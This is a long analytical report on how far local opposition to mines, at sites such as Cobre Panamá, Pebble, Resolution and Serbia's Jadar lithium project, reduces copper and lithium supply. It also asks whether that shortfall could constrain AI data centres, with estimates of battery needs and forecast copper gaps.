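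The 26% is a share of delayed projects, so it overstates how often opposition delays projects overall. If six in ten projects were late and opposition contributed to 26% of those cases, it helped delay about 16% of all projects. Even this figure includes delays of any length. More than two-fifths of the sample are gold mines, so it is only a rough guide to copper.

Campaigners often repeat that 62% of permitting delays involve environmental or community concerns, a statistic from an older ERM survey. Resources for the Future cites it as a 2023 analysis. *Blind spots in the rush for critical minerals could derail energy transition*, by Andrew Bogrand of Oxfam, attributes it to an unnamed study of 72 mining projects, nearly half of which missed their deadlines. The 62% figure appears in ERM's *Critical minerals how the mining sector can accelerate the energy transition*, published during the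 2023 climate talks in Dubai, but ERM describes more than 100 projects, almost 60% of them late. Either Bogrand's account combines two studies or the details changed in the retelling.

In the 2023 survey, permitting contributed to 39% of delays. If opposition or environmental concerns lay behind 62% of those, they contributed to about 24% of all delays through permitting and affected about 14% of all projects, which is close to the one in six from the later survey. Resources for the Future goes too far in attributing the 62% to opposition or environmental concerns "not agency review", because an agency's own biologist can raise an environmental concern as part of its review.

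Delays caused by permitting and by opposition are hard to separate for a similar reason. When residents object to a waste dump and the agency asks for another year of water tests, the company can truthfully report a permitting delay. Companies may also prefer that term because investors expect a permit to arrive eventually but may be less sure that local opposition will end. The effect of opposition can also be overstated, as when campaigners claim to have stopped a mine that had already lost its financing. *Permitting critical minerals* (2026), from the Canadian sustainability institute IISD, reports that cumbersome procedures and poor coordination between agencies cause delays of their own, and that weak engagement with communities makes these delays worse.

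The share of delays that ERM attributes to opposition rose from 17% in 2023 to 26% in 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable because ERM added gold projects to the later survey. The rise may therefore not mean that opposition is growing. ERM also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on these problems.

S&P's average lead time depends on which mines the survey includes. Manalo's average of 16 years covers 232 mines and projects discovered since 1990. The 203 operating mines took 14 years on average. The other 29 have completed feasibility studies but have not opened. They are expected to take nearly 30 years on average, which Manalo attributes largely to permitting. Including them raises the overall average by two years.

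Manalo also writes that 30 years is five times the lead time of the 1990s. But any mine discovered after 1990 and opened before 2000 must have taken less than ten years, whatever the permitting rules were. The slow projects of that decade appear later in the data, so part of the increase comes from the way S&P chose the sample. S&P also leaves out projects that have stalled indefinitely, such as Loma Larga, which dropped off the list after Ecuador revoked its licence. This omission causes an error in the other direction.

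A widely quoted S&P figure of 29 years for American mines has similar problems. According to MetalsWire's *Report Shows U.S. Mining Projects Face Nearly 29-Year Delay*, the National Mining Association, the industry's lobby, paid for part of that study, which assumed that Resolution and Pebble would both start by 2030, though neither will.

The best evidence that opposition matters less than companies suggest comes from British Columbia. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) follows 27 mines that passed their environmental assessment and expected to open by 2022. Seven opened on time, seven opened late and 13 have never operated. Regulation, including the Red Chris lawsuits, was a stated reason in only three of the 20 cases of delay. The most common reason was financial, usually low metal prices or rising costs. Construction of Galore Creek, a copper and gold project, stopped in 2007 because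 costs had risen and market conditions had worsened.

This sample includes only mines that received environmental approval despite any opposition. It excludes five mines that the authorities rejected, and it does not count the years that projects spent waiting for approval. *BC mining groups reject permitting delays, economic benefits study* reports that mining associations said the study played down regulatory problems, and notes that the study thanks several people linked to activism, including a founder of MiningWatch Canada. Neither complaint changes the main result that almost half of the approved mines never produced anything. A list of the mines that opponents have blocked therefore overstates how much metal they have kept off the market.

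### What conflict costs a mining company

ERM calculates that each week of delay costs a $3 billion to $5 billion mine about $20 million in net present value, which is what its future profits are worth today. Resources for the Future attributes the same figure, for mines of the same size, to a 2014 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Both figures probably come from a single estimate that is now 12 years old.

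The estimate of $20 million a week is also high, since it amounts to about $1 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying profits by a year lowers their present value by about 9%, so a loss of $1 billion implies profits worth about $11 billion. That is conceivable for a rich mine that is already built. It is too much for most planned mines, because a company that delays construction also delays paying for it. Bogrand describes the $20 million as lost production, but the ore is still there and the company may sell the copper later.

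Preventing conflict looks cheap by comparison. Resources for the Future cites an estimate by RMI, an energy research group, that meeting the strictest voluntary mining standards can cost as little as 0.4% of a project's capital. For a $3 billion to $5 billion mine, that is $12 million to $20 million, no more than a week of conflict can cost. Many companies still don't do it, perhaps because, as ERM suggests, junior mining companies often hope to sell their deposit to a bigger company and keep a low profile until then. A junior that neglects local residents may have sold its deposit before conflict starts.

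### Cobre Panamá

The biggest recent loss is at Cobre Panamá, an open-pit mine near Panama's Caribbean coast. Its Canadian owner, First Quantum Minerals, started production in 2019 and reported about 350,000 tonnes of copper for 2022. After Panama's Supreme Court ruled the law behind the original contract unconstitutional, the government rushed a new contract through the legislature in October 2023. It allowed the company to operate the mine for 20 years, with an option for 20 more.

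Protests spread across the country within days. Some Panamanians thought the company paid too little, others feared for the forest and the water, and many disliked how the government had made the deal. Demonstrators blocked the main highways for weeks. Local fishermen blocked the mine's port with their boats. This kept out the coal for the mine's power station, and First Quantum had to stop production. On 28 November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the new contract unconstitutional too, and the government ordered the mine to close.

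*Panama commission recommends reopening First Quantum mine* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, puts the mine's output at 1% of world copper production, but 350,000 tonnes a year was closer to 1.5%. In the three years since the mine closed, the lost output comes to about a million tonnes.

The mine may now reopen, though perhaps not for long. On 30 September 2026, sources told Reuters that a government commission would recommend restarting it in partnership with the state (Smith, 2026, *Panama government to recommend copper mine restart through state tie-up, sources say*). The commission's report, published later that day, proposed a restart that would allow an orderly closure at no cost to Panama, and settling First Quantum's arbitration claims. The company's shares fell 31% after the report came out.

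*Panama authorizes First Quantum restart talks* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that the government went further in November and authorised formal negotiations. The first official meeting was on 23 November. The government promised a "transparent and participatory" process and said no decision was imminent, according to *Panama government, First Quantum restart negotiations on Cobre Panama mine* (The Straits Times, 2026).

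The opposition was only partly local, since people in Panama City with no connection to the mine also protested in large numbers. But this is the clearest case of protest taking copper off the market, because the mine was already running and there was no question of whether it could secure funding or find ore.

### Resolution, Pebble and Twin Metals

The three American projects that commentators cite most often have all faced opposition for well over a decade, but by the end of 2026 their prospects had diverged.

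Resolution is a copper deposit a kilometre underground near Superior, Arizona. Its owners, Rio Tinto and BHP, have said it could produce up to a billion pounds of copper a year, or about 450,000 tonnes. The land above the deposit, including Oak Flat, a site sacred to the San Carlos Apache and other tribes, would sink and leave a crater about three kilometres wide. The companies' chosen mining method cannot leave the surface intact, so there is little room for compromise.

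Congress approved a land swap for the Resolution Copper project in 2014, but the companies waited 12 years for the land. The first Trump administration published the final environmental study in January 2021, and the Biden administration withdrew it weeks later. A federal appeals court blocked the transfer in 2025 but lifted its order in March 2026, and the swap went through that month. In July, Resolution Copper (2026) announced a $54 million trust for tribes. In November, Rio Tinto approved another $144 million for engineering and shaft equipment, on top of about $500 million of earlier spending (Smith, 2026, *Rio Tinto approves $144 million investment to advance Resolution Copper project*).

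Opponents have not given up, and Canadian Mining Journal's *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after land battle win* (2026) describes continuing legal and cultural tensions. The project still needs state permits for air, water and waste. Rio Tinto's head of copper has said production could slip from 2030 to the mid-2030s, according to Manalo. Five years at full output would yield more than two million tonnes of copper, but a mine this deep would take years to reach that level. None of that copper would have been available in 2026 anyway.

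Pebble's prospects are much worse. It is one of the largest undeveloped copper and gold deposits in the world and lies in the headwaters of Bristol Bay, which supports a huge wild salmon fishery. In 2021 its owner, Northern Dynasty, planned to produce about 145,000 tonnes (320 million pounds) of copper a year. The Army Corps of Engineers had refused a permit in 2020, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a rarely invoked Clean Water Act power to prohibit the mine from dumping waste in the streams and wetlands around the deposit.

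On 1 December 2026 a federal judge, Sharon Gleason, upheld most of that veto. Alaska Beacon's *Federal judge upholds EPA’s extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska* (2026) reports that she accepted three of the EPA's four findings of harm, including the permanent loss of 8.5 miles of salmon streams. She ruled against the part covering alternative designs that affect wetlands and asked for further arguments on it. Trustees for Alaska's *Court upholds hard-won victory against Pebble mine* (2026) says the veto rules out any similar large mine in the area. The law firm represents opponents of the mine, but the veto's terms support its reading.

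Pebble's opponents had unusually large economic interests at stake. Commercial fishermen, tribes and the region's Native corporation all depend on the salmon, so the mine threatened an existing industry as well as a landscape. Even the Trump administration, which wants more mining, defended Biden's veto of the mine in court (Willson, 2026, *Trump defends Biden’s Alaska mine veto in court*).

Twin Metals is the smallest of the three. Its owner, the Chilean company Antofagasta, has planned an underground mine that would process 20,000 tons of ore a day. If the ore is about 0.6% copper, that comes to nearly 40,000 tonnes of copper a year. The site drains into the Boundary Waters, a wilderness of lakes and rivers, and the ore contains sulphides, which can form sulphuric acid when exposed to air and water.

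In April 2026 Congress reversed a federal ban on mining across about 350 square miles of the Boundary Waters watershed (MPR News, *Walz executive order moves to block copper mining near the Boundary Waters*, 2026). Four months later Governor Tim Walz told state agencies to stop issuing permits and leases there for copper-nickel mines. These mines need state approval even on federal land (Van Oot, *What to know about Walz's sweeping ban on mining*, 2026). In September the state also cancelled one of Twin Metals' mineral leases (MPR News, *Minnesota DNR ends Twin Metals lease for land near Boundary Waters*, 2026). But Walz leaves office in January, and the next governor can withdraw his order.

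People who live near a mine rarely all agree about it. In polls, most Minnesotans oppose mining near the Boundary Waters, but building unions and many people in the north of the state want the jobs. One union called Walz's order "a slap in the face".

### Peru

Disputes in Peru are usually over mines that have already opened. Las Bambas, an Andean mine owned mainly by the Chinese-controlled company MMG, can produce over 400,000 tonnes of copper a year. Its trucks carry concentrate for hundreds of kilometres, partly along unpaved roads through villages whose residents complain of dust, noise and broken promises. Residents have blocked the route for more than 400 days in total since the mine opened in 2016.

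In April 2022 members of two communities camped inside the mine and stopped production for about 50 days. A mine of this size produces roughly 1,100 tonnes of copper a day, so the stoppage reduced output by about 55,000 tonnes. Output for the year fell to about 255,000 tonnes, partly because of lower ore grades. MMG later reached an agreement with one of the communities, Huancuire, that let it develop a new pit. In the first half of 2025 the mine produced over 200,000 tonnes.

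Many of the people who block the road at Las Bambas want compensation, jobs or contracts, which a company can provide. The conflict over Tía María, a Southern Copper project near the coast, has been more bitter. Farmers in the Tambo valley feared for their irrigation water, and several people died in clashes in 2011 and 2015. Southern Copper suspended the project both times. The company had hoped to open the mine, designed to produce 120,000 tonnes of copper a year, in the early 2010s. It restarted work in 2024 and plans to start production in 2027. Opponents have delayed the mine by about 15 years but have not stopped it so far.

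### What permitting reform can change

American governments have tried to shorten these disputes by speeding up permitting. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set time and page limits for federal environmental reviews, and the fast track for mineral projects followed in 2025. Breakthrough Institute's *Getting Critical Minerals Right* warns that such deadlines can delay mines, because a rushed agency may produce an inadequate review that opponents then challenge in court. The Breakthrough Institute generally favours building more, but it still raises this concern.

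The history of the American projects suggests that removing federal obstacles or setting federal deadlines is not always enough to get a mine built. Congress removed the federal obstacle to Twin Metals, but the state put up another. The federal timetable has NorthMet's permitting ending by June 2027, but the main bottlenecks are at the state level. A federal deadline would not have saved Pebble either, because the EPA had already rejected the mine. Of these projects, only Resolution has clearly gained from the change of government in Washington, and its copper is still about a decade away.

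Reform can speed up a project that is waiting for an understaffed agency. It helps less when people object to the mine itself, and Manalo expects local communities and Indigenous groups to remain decisive however governments change their procedures. Some delay is also useful. The Red Chris lawsuits held up a mine for years, but the courts agreed that the government had not assessed it properly.

Companies sometimes redesign a blocked mine so that it can go ahead. Hudbay's Rosemont project in Arizona lost in court in 2019 over its plan to pile waste rock on public land. Hudbay renamed the project Copper World and redesigned it to start on private land, so the first phase no longer needed the main federal permits. *Copper World to start building mine this year; 1,000 construction jobs planned* (Davis, 2026) reported in October that construction would begin before the end of the year. Hudbay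 expects the mine to produce about 85,000 tonnes of copper a year.

Many other mines get permits much more easily. British Columbia issued six major mine permits in twelve months, including extensions of the Highland Valley and Copper Mountain copper mines, according to *KSM shows how difficult it is to build a mine in Canada*. Most of the six involved existing mines or old mining sites, where neighbours already know what to expect. Extensions matter for copper supply in the next few years because they can produce much sooner than new mines.

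### Adding up the copper

There is no complete count of the copper that opposition keeps off the market. The six mines below include the most prominent cases, and their tonnages come from the companies' own reports and plans.

| Mine | Copper, tonnes a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, Arizona | up to 450,000 | Land secured; production possible in the mid-2030s |
| Cobre Panamá, Panama | 350,000 | Shut since November 2023; talks began in November 2026 |
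| Pebble, Alaska | 145,000 | Court upheld most of the federal veto in December 2026 |
| Tía María, Peru | 120,000 | Work restarted in 2024; production planned for 2027 |
| Copper World, Arizona | 85,000 | Construction due to begin by the end of 2026 |
| Twin Metals, Minnesota | 40,000 | State has barred new permits and leases |

Without Resolution, which could not have opened by now, the total is 740,000 tonnes a year, or about 3% of the 23 million tonnes that the world's mines produced in 2025. This total assumes that all four of the unopened mines would be running at full output if nobody had opposed them. In British Columbia, only 14 of the 27 approved mines ever operated. At that rate, the four would produce about 200,000 tonnes a year instead of 390,000, and the total would fall to 550,000 tonnes, or 2.4% of world mine output. The rate is a crude guide, because most of the mines in that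 province produce coal, gold or gravel. Tía María and Copper World also look more likely than average to operate, since their owners are still spending money on them.

The list omits NorthMet, the occasional stoppages at Las Bambas, and Panguna in Papua New Guinea, which has been shut since an armed uprising in 1989. Wafi-Golpu, in the same country, would add about 160,000 tonnes a year. Geologists found it in 1990 and it will not open before 2030, but S&P Global (2025) attributes the delay partly to a dispute between the national and provincial governments over dumping waste at sea, and partly to bargaining over the profits, so only some of the delay is due to local opposition. Even if a full count doubled the estimate, the total would be about 1.1 million tonnes a year, or 5% of mine output.

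Accidents can reduce copper output by a similar amount in a bad year. In September 2025 a mudslide killed seven workers at Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper mines. Its operator, Freeport-McMoRan, estimated that the mine's output in 2026 would be about 35%, or roughly 270,000 tonnes, below plan. Tremors and flooding at Kamoa-Kakula, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had already cut that mine's 2025 production forecast by about 150,000 tonnes. Mines usually recover from accidents within a few years, whereas Cobre Panamá has already been shut for three.

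Low prices have reduced copper supply on the same scale. In 2015 the trading and mining company Glencore suspended two African operations for 18 months, which took 400,000 tonnes of copper off the market. Low prices also stop projects before any protest begins, and nobody counts those projects.

Ageing mines are a bigger problem than local opposition. When the copper content of the ore falls from 0.8% to 0.6%, miners have to dig and crush a third more rock for the same amount of metal. Yergin and colleagues expect annual output to fall by an average of half a million tonnes each year after 2030 if no new mines open. Each year's fall is about as large as the whole estimate of copper lost to local opposition. Opposition makes this worse by holding back replacement mines, and its effect on supply could be much larger in the 2030s than it is now.

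For now, the loss is too small to hold back AI unless data centres bear far more than their share of it. If every buyer in the 28-million-tonne market took the same percentage cut, a shortfall of 550,000 tonnes would leave data centres with 2% less copper. Opponents would have to keep 2.8 million tonnes a year off the market, the output of eight mines the size of Cobre Panamá, to leave them with 10% less.

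## Lithium mines and the batteries of data centres

The lithium market is much smaller than the copper market, so a single blocked mine affects it more. The mine that Rio Tinto planned in Serbia's Jadar valley would have produced the equivalent of about 4.5% of the world's 2024 lithium output. The effect of its loss on AI depends on how much lithium data centres need and how easily they can do without it.

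### Where the lithium goes

Lithium supports a data centre in three places. One is the uninterruptible power supply inside the building. Older sites use lead-acid batteries there, while many newer ones use lithium-ion because it takes up less room and lasts longer.

Some AI sites have rows of battery containers outside the building. These batteries smooth the site's power demand during a training run and keep the site running through grid faults. They can also supply part of the site's power at peak hours, which may persuade a utility to connect it sooner.

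The largest batteries that serve a data centre may be many kilometres away and belong to someone else. A data centre that runs on solar power needs either batteries somewhere on the grid or another power station to supply it at night.

### The lithium behind one gigawatt

Most storage batteries use lithium iron phosphate, a cheap and durable chemistry, and basic physics sets the minimum amount of lithium they need. A mole of lithium weighs 6.94 grams and carries 26.8 ampere-hours of charge, which is 86 watt-hours at the cell's 3.2 volts. A kilowatt-hour therefore needs at least 81 grams of lithium. The industry usually counts in lithium carbonate, the compound many refineries sell, and 81 grams of lithium makes 0.43 kilograms of it. Real cells need more because some of the lithium never moves between the electrodes and factories waste some, so 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour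 is a reasonable allowance.

A backup system that can supply one gigawatt for five minutes stores 83 megawatt-hours. A complete spare set raises the total to 167 megawatt-hours, which requires about 100 tonnes of lithium carbonate.

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis is a useful guide to on-site storage. The company installed 150 megawatts of Tesla's Megapack batteries, matching the site's first grid connection. A Megapack stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours and delivers up to 1.9 megawatts, so it can run at full power for about two hours. A one-gigawatt site with batteries in the same proportion would have two gigawatt-hours of storage, containing the equivalent of 1,200 tonnes of lithium carbonate.

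Solar power needs far more. In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned companies Masdar and EWEC are building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver one gigawatt day and night. At the same rate, those batteries contain 11,400 tonnes.

The US Geological Survey put world mine output of lithium in 2024 at 240,000 tonnes, equivalent to about 1.28 million tonnes of lithium carbonate.

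| Batteries for a one-gigawatt site | Storage, GWh | Lithium carbonate, tonnes | Share of 2024 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup for five minutes, with a spare set | 0.17 | 100 | 0.01% |
| On-site storage for two hours | 2 | 1,200 | 0.1% |
| Storage for round-the-clock solar power | 19 | 11,400 | 0.9% |

Operators buy these batteries once and keep them for ten years or more. If data centres have 20 to 25 gigawatts of storage by 2030, as Spencer and Singh expect, and it can supply full power for two hours, it will contain 24,000 to 30,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate. That is about 2% of one year's output, and the purchases will be spread over several years.

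The answer would change if AI ran mainly on solar power. S&P Global's fastest build-out adds 30 gigawatts of data centres a year. Powering all of them with solar and batteries, as in Abu Dhabi, would take about 340,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year, or 27% of 2024 output. A lithium shortage could then slow AI, or at least push developers towards gas. So far, most developers buy power from a mixed grid or burn gas on site.

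### Jadar

Rio Tinto's geologists discovered jadarite, a mineral containing lithium and boron, in the Jadar valley in 2004. The company planned an underground mine and a processing plant. According to *Rio Tinto puts Jadar lithium project on backburner*, they would have produced 58,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year, starting in 2027 at the earliest. Engineering News' *Serbian court rules govt decision to revoke lithium project permit unconstitutional* reports that output could have covered 90% of Europe's lithium needs at the time.

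Many people in the valley farm, and they feared for their soil and water. Environmentalists collected 30,000 signatures in 2021 and 2022 for a law to halt lithium exploration, according to the mining magazine The Assay. From late 2021, protesters across the country blocked roads. In January 2022, three months before an election, the government revoked the project's spatial plan, which defined the mining area, and its other permits. "It's over," said the prime minister, Ana Brnabić, according to the German broadcaster DW.

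Rio Tinto stayed in Serbia and kept working in the background, as Balkan Green Energy News' *Serbia officially revives Rio Tinto's lithium mining project Jadar* (2024) describes. On 11 July 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had exceeded its powers by revoking the plan. The government restored the plan five days later, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. That month the government also signed a partnership with the European Union on lithium, batteries and electric cars. Rio Tinto still needed environmental approval and a mining licence.

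The protests returned at once, and tens of thousands of people marched in Belgrade that August. Mikhail Korostikov of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy told S&P Global that an opposition alliance had taken up the issue to "land a blow" against President Aleksandar Vučić. *Cultural mobilisation in Serbia’s anti-lithium movement* (Markovic, 2025) places the campaign in the country's longer history of civic protest and democratic struggle.

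In November 2024 a canopy at Novi Sad's railway station collapsed and killed 16 people, and students began a movement against corruption much larger than the one against the Jadar mine. The two soon overlapped. According to Berliner Gazette's *Students against Mining*, students who cycled across Europe in 2025 to draw attention to Serbia also carried a message about the mine. The European Commission meanwhile put Jadar on its list of strategic projects.

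Balkan Green Energy News' *Rio Tinto mothballed Jadar Project* (2025) reports that in November 2025 an internal Rio Tinto memo put the project, by then valued at $2.95 billion, into "care and maintenance", which means keeping a site safe without developing it. The memo gave "lack of progress in permitting" as the reason. But lithium prices were then about 85% below their 2022 peak, and the company's new chief executive, Simon Trott, wanted to cut spending. The company also had better options, having bought the producer Arcadium Lithium for $6.7 billion. Trott had said of its lithium projects that "the bar is really high", as quoted in Australian Mining's *Rio sharpens lithium focus*.

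Opposition was probably still the main cause. Without it, Rio Tinto might have had its permits in 2022, when lithium prices peaked and the company was keen to build. After years of delay, the lithium market had slumped, and a mine that still lacked permits was easy to cut.

Rio Tinto has kept its rights. In *Rio Tinto for EWB* (2025), the company told European Western Balkans that it was assessing the project's costs and resources and would not speculate on the result. In May 2026, *Jadar Lithium Project*, from the trade site MiningSEE, described the mine as suspended but not cancelled. According to NSPM's *Дубравка Ђедовић Хандановић*, the mining minister still hoped in August that Serbia would use its lithium, provided that Rio Tinto met every legal condition.

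That government then lost power in the election of 25 October 2026, when the Students' List won 140 of the 250 seats in parliament and ended the ruling party's 14 years of dominance (Rakic, 2026, *Serbia’s new parliament constituted*). One of the list's candidates was Zlatko Kokanović, a farmer from the valley. *Revolta contra el pla extractiu de Rio Tinto a Sèrbia* (Latorre, 2026) describes him telling a crowd of almost 150,000 in Belgrade that Rio Tinto would never dig. He has promised to seek a permanent ban on lithium and boron mining, according to NSPM's *Златко Кокановић*.

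The vote was about much more than lithium, and the new majority may not adopt his position. The mining programme described in Glas Srpske's *Studentski plan za rudarstvo* (2026) promises to establish what Serbia has underground, what it is worth and how much of that value stays in the country. It criticises officials for still classifying reserves under rules from 1979 that do not mention lithium. On 3 December the list was still consulting on forming a government, according to European Western Balkans' *Serbia's new government could be formed by the end of the year* (2026). The mine also faces a criminal complaint alleging that approvals from 2016 to 2020 were illegal, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Serbian environmentalists file criminal complaint about Rio Tinto's lithium project Jadar*.

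Even so, the loss of Jadar is weak evidence that local opposition can constrain AI. The mine's annual output would have supplied enough lithium for two-hour batteries at 48 one-gigawatt data centres, more than the world would build in a year even on S&P Global's fastest forecast. Europe's carmakers had far more to gain from the mine than AI companies did.

### Nevada, Portugal, the Czech Republic and Chile

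The Thacker Pass mine in Nevada went ahead despite opposition. The federal government approved it in January 2021, and several tribes, a rancher and environmental groups sued. The tribes hold the area sacred, partly because American soldiers massacred Paiute people there in 1865. Courts refused to stop the work, and in 2023 an appeals court upheld the approval and construction began. The federal government has since lent the project more than $2 billion and taken a small stake in its owner, Lithium Americas.

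In northern Portugal, Savannah Resources wants to dig open pits at Barroso, near villages whose traditional farming the UN's food agency lists as agricultural heritage. The Portuguese environment agency gave the mine conditional approval in 2023. The villagers own some of the land in common. When they refused to let the company onto it, the government granted the company temporary access. Savannah's target for first production has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

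Opposition has mattered less at Cínovec, on the Czech border with Germany, where the Czech power company ČEZ and its Australian partner plan an underground lithium mine. Residents objected to the first site for the processing plant, and the companies chose another beside a coal power station. But the ore is low-grade and expensive to process, and the feasibility study took years longer than planned, so the mine might well be late even with full local support.

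Companies have produced lithium from Chile's Atacama salt flat for decades by pumping salty groundwater into ponds, where the sun evaporates it. The area is one of the driest on Earth, and Indigenous communities worry about their water. In January 2024, some of them blocked the roads for several days because the state copper company, Codelco, and the lithium producer SQM had negotiated a partnership without them. The partnership went ahead and plans to raise output. The other producer, Albemarle, has paid communities 3.5% of its sales revenue under a 2016 agreement. As at Las Bambas in Peru, much of the conflict is over the terms of mining, and production has mostly continued.

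| Mine | Lithium carbonate equivalent, tonnes a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jadar, Serbia | 58,000 planned | Suspended since November 2025 |
| Thacker Pass, Nevada | 40,000 planned in the first phase | Under construction; completion planned for late 2027 |
| Cínovec, Czech Republic | about 26,000 planned | In development |
| Barroso, Portugal | about 25,000 planned | In development; production planned for 2028 |
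| Atacama, Chile | about 260,000 produced in 2024 | Operating; expansion planned |

The three unbuilt European mines would together produce about 109,000 tonnes a year, equal to 8.5% of world output in 2024. That is a larger share than opponents have kept off the copper market, even if part of the delay at Cínovec has other causes.

### Supply grew elsewhere

While these projects were delayed, other mines more than made up for the missing output. According to the US Geological Survey, world production rose from about 107,000 tonnes of lithium in 2021 to 240,000 in 2024. The increase equals about 700,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year, or about twelve times the planned output of Jadar. Most of the increase came from Australia, China, South America and Zimbabwe.

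Rio Tinto itself aims to triple its lithium production by 2028, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto sees lithium as fastest-growing division, executive says* (2026), and is investing heavily in the Rincon project in Argentina. The IEA expects output in Latin America and the Caribbean, which produces a quarter of the world's lithium, to grow by nearly half by the end of the decade. Based on 2024 volumes, that increase would be almost three times Jadar's planned output.

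Lithium supply can expand this quickly because lithium is a common element, and because companies can open a mine or add evaporation ponds faster than they can develop a large copper deposit. If opponents in Serbia keep Rio Tinto out of their valley, the company can invest in Argentina instead. That does not help a European government that wants a domestic supply. A mine alone would not give Europe batteries either, because Europe would also need factories for cathodes, the part of a battery that holds most of its lithium. The IEA estimates that outside China, the dominant supplier, planned cathode capacity is only about a third of projected lithium mining capacity.

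### What moved the price

Lithium prices have followed a classic mining cycle. Carmakers rushed to secure supplies in 2021 and 2022, and the price of lithium carbonate reached roughly $80,000 a tonne. Miners expanded, but the new supply arrived as growth in electric-car sales slowed, and by the end of 2024 the price had fallen to near $10,000. Several Australian mines closed or cut production because they were losing money.

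Prices then more than doubled by early 2026. The IEA attributes the rise to strong demand for energy storage and constrained supply. Data centres contributed to that demand, but most storage batteries go to electricity grids.

Local opposition can explain very little of the constraint. Even on the schedule Rio Tinto announced in 2021, before the government revoked its permits, Jadar would have made its first sales only in 2026 and reached full output in 2029. Thacker Pass would have been starting up at best. Barroso might have been running if no one had opposed it, but its 25,000 tonnes would have added about 2% to world supply.

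Mine closures and government action had a larger effect. In August 2025 the Chinese battery maker CATL stopped work at a mine in Jiangxi province when its licence expired, which removed about 3% of world lithium supply. Zimbabwe has also restricted its lithium exports.

Lithium companies cut investment by around 40% in 2025, and exploration spending on lithium and nickel fell by about 45%, according to the IEA. A mine that a company decided not to start in 2025 would not have produced anything by early 2026, so these cuts do not explain the price rise, but they could lead to a shortage around 2030. The IEA expects a deficit to persist through 2035, although a smaller one than it forecast a year earlier. Higher prices should revive some of the shelved projects, and opponents will then have more influence, because they could stop mines that investors are ready to fund.

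The rise adds very little to the cost of a data centre. At 0.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, an increase from $10,000 to $20,000 a tonne adds $6 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour of storage. The two gigawatt-hours at a one-gigawatt site would cost $12 million more, about 0.1% of the site's $13 billion cost at S&P Global's rate. The IEA calculates that tripling battery material prices would raise the price of storage systems by only about 5%.

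### What a data centre can use instead

Lead-acid batteries can still provide backup power. They cost less to buy than lithium-ion batteries, but they are two to three times as bulky for the same output and usually need replacing after about five years. They also wear out quickly if they charge and discharge all day, so they are a poor choice for smoothing the power demand of a training run. Flywheels, heavy rotors that store energy as they spin, can supply power for the 10 to 15 seconds that a diesel generator takes to start. Some data centres have relied on flywheels for decades, with no batteries in their backup systems.

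Sodium-ion batteries are the closest replacement for lithium-ion batteries in outdoor storage. They work in much the same way and can be charged and discharged daily. They hold less energy per kilogram, so a site needs more containers, which is a minor problem on open land. When lithium was cheap, sodium-ion cells cost somewhat more than lithium iron phosphate cells, but the gap narrows as lithium prices rise. The main drawback is that switching would take time, because few factories make sodium-ion cells in quantity, and most of those are in China.

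Most data centres already have diesel generators for long power cuts. Running them more often would be expensive and would emit roughly 0.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, plus nitrogen oxides that harm people nearby, so air-quality permits usually limit the generators' hours.

Gas turbines can replace both the solar farm and its batteries. A new gas plant costs more than $2,000 per kilowatt, or $2 billion per gigawatt, and buyers of large turbines wait several years for delivery. An efficient plant emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so supplying one gigawatt for a year would release about 3.5 million tonnes.

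A gas turbine cannot adjust its output fast enough to match the quickest swings in a training run's power demand, so a site with its own gas plant still needs capacitors or batteries to smooth the load. Operators can also keep the load steady by having the chips run useless calculations during pauses in training, but this wastes electricity.

A lithium shortage would force few developers to go that far. At lithium's 2022 peak price, the lithium in a one-gigawatt site's two-hour batteries would cost $96 million. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening such a site a year late would cost more than $5 billion.

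## Who goes without when copper is short

A forecast gap between copper supply and demand cannot actually occur, because nobody can use copper that does not exist. By the forecast year, supply will have risen or demand will have fallen until the two are equal.

When copper runs short, buyers usually bid up the price until some of them use less. The higher price also makes it worthwhile to collect more scrap and mine poorer ore. A gap of 10 million tonnes is therefore an estimate of the combined drop in demand and rise in supply that higher prices will have to bring about. Opponents who block mines limit the extra supply, so buyers have to cut back more, though the forecasts don't show which buyers would do so.

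### The forecast gaps and the present surplus

The IEA expects copper supply to fall 25% short of demand in 2035. In its forecast from the previous year, the gap was about 30%, and it attributes the improvement to new projects, particularly in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia. Yergin and colleagues expect a similar gap five years later, with supply 10 million tonnes short in 2040, or 24% of their forecast demand.

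The S&P Global forecast is unclear about how many new mines it already includes. The text describes the 2040 mine output as what the world would get without new mines or expansions, but according to a note to the main chart, supply includes risk-adjusted output from "committed, probable and possible projects". If the note is right, the gap will be harder to close than the text suggests, because the forecast already includes some of the projects that would help close it.

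The International Copper Study Group (ICSG), an intergovernmental body that collects copper statistics, forecasts the production and use of refined copper only a year or two ahead. In October 2026, it forecast that production would exceed use by 104,000 tonnes in 2026 and 368,000 tonnes in 2027, according to 网易's *明年预计过剩36.8万吨，全球精炼铜供需格局生变？* (2026). Jamasmie (2026), in *Copper surplus to widen as refined output rebounds*, notes that the ICSG expects the surplus to grow despite demand from AI and data centres.

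| Forecaster | Year | Forecast balance | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSG | 2026 | surplus of 104,000 tonnes | 0.4% |
| ICSG | 2027 | surplus of 368,000 tonnes | 1.3% |
| IEA | 2035 | shortfall | 25% |
| S&P Global | 2040 | shortfall of 10 million tonnes | 24% |

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects copper demand to exceed supply by 20 million tonnes in 2050. EconoTimes' *Copper Demand Could Exceed Supply by 20 Million Metric Tons in 2050* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that closing the gap would take $332 billion of investment in new mines. That is a modest sum over 24 years, but money alone does not overcome local opposition to a mine.

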